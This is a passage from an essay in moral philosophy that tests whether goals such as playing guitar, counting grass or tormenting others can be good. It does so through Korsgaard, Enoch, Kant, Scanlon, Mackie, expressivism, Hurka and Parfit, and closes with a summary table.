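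The grass-counter fares worse on her account than on most others. If he really takes no pleasure in company, he lacks something that nearly all people need. But people live in many ways, and there has usually been room for a few hermits. The guitarist fares better, because people make music together almost everywhere.

### What acting commits us to

Korsgaard tries to show that the tormentor is already committed to the standard he breaks, whatever he happens to want. In her 1992 lectures, *The Sources of Normativity*, she starts from what a person must accept in order to act at all:

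1. People can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it, so they need reasons.
2. They get their reasons from some idea of who they are, such as a mother, a doctor or a musician.
3. They can give up any one of these identities, but if they had none they would have no reason to do anything.
4. They need such an identity because they are human, so it can matter to them only if their humanity does.
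5. Anyone who acts must therefore value humanity, at least in himself.

The tormentor could accept all this and stop there. He values his own humanity, and he grants that his victims value theirs. Korsgaard admits that consistency can't force him to go further, so she appeals to language. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that no word can have a meaning that only one person could possibly understand. Korsgaard thinks reasons must be shareable in the same way. When someone calls your name in the street, you can keep walking, but you will be ignoring her and will probably feel you should give her an excuse.

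Korsgaard then imagines that you are tormenting her and asks, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" You see that you would resent it and would think the other person had an obligation to stop. You would think so just because you are a person, and she is a person too. You might say that you are a special case because you are you. She thinks you can't really believe this, because if you understand her words, you have already admitted that she is someone too.

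But a tormentor has to understand his victims' words to enjoy them, so he knows that they are people and that they want him to stop. Korsgaard needs to show that their reason for wanting him to stop is also a reason for him to stop, and his understanding what they say may not be enough. An egoist will say that she has described only how hard people find it to ignore one another. She answers that people do reason together, as when a teacher and a student agree on a time to meet, and that if we can share meanings we should be able to share reasons. But this example favors her case, since the teacher and the student both want to meet.

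Enoch makes a different objection, that even if Korsgaard is right about what acting involves, someone could ask why he should care about being an agent. He might be happy as a "shmagent", Enoch's word for a creature much like an agent but without the aims that agency requires. Enoch thinks the rules of agency bind only people who have a reason to be agents, just as the rules of chess bind only people who have a reason to play chess.

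Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency is different because nobody can step outside it to consider whether to take part. A chess player can stop playing and think about whether chess is worth playing, but anyone who thinks about whether to be an agent is weighing reasons, which is what agents do. Even a woman who takes a sleeping pill, and so stops being an agent for the night, is acting as an agent when she decides to take it.

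*New Shmagency Worries* (2019) accepts that an agent would defeat herself by trying to become a shmagent, but argues that there could be shmagents already outside agency who are considering whether to enter it. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that Korsgaard's general approach doesn't need a reason to be an agent. The nature of agency could still give reasons to every agent.

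Enoch's question doesn't help the tormentor much. The tormentor makes plans and weighs the risk to his job, so he is clearly an agent. He has a better reply, which is that being an agent commits him to very little, perhaps only to taking the means to his ends. Ferrero defends the claim that agency is inescapable but doesn't try to show which moral rules follow from it. Gibbard's coherent Caligula seems to be as much an agent as anyone else.

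### What others could accept

To test the principle a person is acting on, Immanuel Kant asks whether she could will that everyone act on it. He calls this principle a maxim, and it includes both her act and the end she does it for. Korsgaard explains the test with an example from Plato. A man may keep his own weapon because he wants it, and he may refuse to return yours if you have gone mad and might hurt somebody. But he may not refuse to return yours just because he wants it. He has the same end when he keeps his own weapon, and he does the same act when he keeps yours because you are mad, so neither the end nor the act is wrong on its own, and the wrong lies in how they are combined.

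We can therefore usually apply the test to a goal only together with what someone does to reach it. Wanting to play the guitar is fine, but stealing a guitar to play it isn't. The tormentor's goal is unusual because it is hard to think of a way to pursue it that would pass. If everyone humiliated whoever they could for fun, other people would humiliate him too, and he presumably doesn't want that.

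However, a tough enough tormentor might accept the risk. He could also word his maxim so narrowly that it applied only to department heads with his date of birth. The test can rule out harmless actions too. The guitarist may practise in the village hall at seven in the morning because nobody else does, but if everyone did the same, the hall would be full. Kant's defenders answer that we should look at the principle people really act on. The guitarist's principle is to use the hall when it is free, which everyone could do. The tormentor's is to hurt people because he enjoys it, and his date of birth isn't part of it. This reply helps with the problem of wording, but not with the tormentor who would accept the risk.

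In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. To apply this to the tormentor, we compare the objections each person could raise. If a principle allows a manager to humiliate his staff for pleasure, they can object that they will live in fear and lose confidence in their work, while his objection to a ban is that he will lose some enjoyment. Their objection is much stronger, so he can't reasonably reject the ban, and humiliating them is wrong even if he never agrees.

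Critics say "reasonably" already contains the moral answer. Scanlon can reply that the staff object to humiliation because it frightens and hurts them, not because it is wrong, and we can establish that it frightens and hurts them without settling any moral question. We do have to judge that their fear matters more than the manager's fun, but he would need an unusual argument to deny it. He can more easily say he doesn't care whether others could accept his principles. Scanlon thinks people have good reason to want to live with others on terms those others could accept, but a person can have a reason and not respond to it.

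Animals are a problem for both approaches, since a cat can't agree to a principle or reject one. Korsgaard recognises that animal pain is a difficulty for a theory based on the value of humanity. She tries to solve it by treating pain as an animal's way of perceiving a reason to change its condition, so that animals can have reasons without being able to reflect on them.

These tests limit people's goals but don't rank the ones they allow. The guitarist and the grass-counter both pass, as long as she doesn't play at midnight and he keeps out of other people's gardens. Kant thought people have a duty to develop their talents, but the grass-counter already uses his to solve difficult mathematical problems for a living. Asking what others could accept would hardly help someone decide whether to spend the next ten years playing music or counting grass.

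### Perhaps no goal is good

The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie thought these searches fail because there is nothing to find. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held a view much like Finlay's about the ordinary, relational uses of "good". But he thought people also use the word in a non-relational sense and are always mistaken when they do, a view called an error theory. In his 1977 book *Ethics*, he argues that differences between moral codes are easier to explain by people's different ways of life than by some people seeing the truth more clearly than others. He also thought a value independent of all wants would be very strange, because just knowing about it would have to give a person a reason to act, whatever they cared about.

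Mackie could still criticise the tormentor. He could truly say that the man causes misery, that his victims want him to stop, and that his goal is bad relative to ends most people share. He could also help get the man dismissed. But he couldn't truly say that the goal is bad whatever anyone wants. Many people will feel more certain that it is bad in this sense than they do about any premise in Mackie's arguments. He could reply that they would feel just as certain if they had learned to condemn cruelty because condemning it helps people live together.

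Expressivists think Mackie misunderstood what people do when they call a goal good. In their view, people are expressing an attitude, such as approval or a plan to act a certain way, rather than describing a property the goal might lack. This explains Moore's open question rather well, because a person can know all the facts about a goal and still be deciding whether to approve of it.

On this view, someone who calls the tormentor's goal bad is expressing her opposition to it, and usually urging others to oppose it too. She and the tormentor disagree even if they agree about every fact, as two people do when one wants a window open and the other wants it shut. The British philosopher Simon Blackburn denies that this view implies cruelty would be fine if people came to approve of it. An expressivist can oppose cruelty in every situation she can imagine, including one in which she has learned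 to enjoy it, and she expresses that opposition when she says cruelty would still be bad.

Expressivists also have to explain how moral arguments can be valid. A speaker can say "If humiliating people is bad, then paying someone to humiliate them is bad" without disapproving of anything. If she adds that humiliating people is bad, it follows that paying someone to do it is bad. The argument is valid only if "humiliating people is bad" means the same thing both times, but it expresses disapproval only the second time. Expressivists have proposed several solutions, and philosophers still argue about whether any of them works.

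Mackie and the expressivists can both condemn the tormentor and stop him, but they can't say he has overlooked a fact about value that holds regardless of anyone's attitudes.

### Three different verdicts

Calling a goal good can mean that it is good for the person who has it, that it is morally permissible, or that it is worth pursuing. A goal can meet one of these standards and fail another. Caring for patients through an epidemic is a worthwhile and permissible goal, but it may be very bad for the nurse who has it. A doctor who tests a promising vaccine on prisoners without their consent has a worthwhile goal but pursues it in an impermissible way.

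"Good for" is ambiguous. Hurka (2020), in *Against 'Good For'/'Well-Being', for 'Simply Good'*, points out that the phrase is often only descriptive. Regular oil changes are good for a car, and someone who says a tax cut was good for the rich may mean only that it gave them money. The phrase can also mean that something simply good happens in a person's own life. Hurka argues that ethics needs no third sense. If he is right, two people can agree that the tormentor enjoys himself but disagree about whether this makes his life better, because only one of them thinks enjoying cruelty is good.

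Even theorists who judge a person's good by his desires disagree about which desires count. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit describes a "Success Theory" on which only desires about one's own life count. Ruth, whose teacher flattered her, wants to play well, not merely to believe that she does, so on this theory she is worse off if she doesn't play well, even if she never finds out. Suppose the tormentor wants a former colleague to be miserable in her new job, and she is, but he never hears about it. On the Success Theory, her misery does him no good, because his desire was about her life.

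The three test goals might come out like this:

| Goal | Good for its holder? | Permissible? | Worth pursuing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing the guitar well | Probably | Yes, at reasonable hours | Yes |
| Counting blades of grass | Yes, if he is as Rawls describes him | Yes | Doubtful, apart from his enjoyment |
| Making others suffer | Perhaps, if enjoyment is enough | No | No, if the victims' pain counts |

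The last column is the most open to dispute because it relies on something like Parfit's reasons. Mackie would reject it if it is meant to hold regardless of what anyone wants. An expressivist would read it as a record of what its author is willing to recommend.

The grass-counter fails only there, if he fails at all. He wrongs nobody, and counting may be the best thing available to him, but it is hard to recommend counting to anyone who could enjoy something else. The tormentor's goal is impermissible even if it makes him happy and keeps his department efficient.

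The two men therefore call for different responses. A friend might invite the grass-counter to try chess, but should drop the subject if he isn't interested. The tormentor's colleagues can stop him without first showing that he would be happier if he were kinder.
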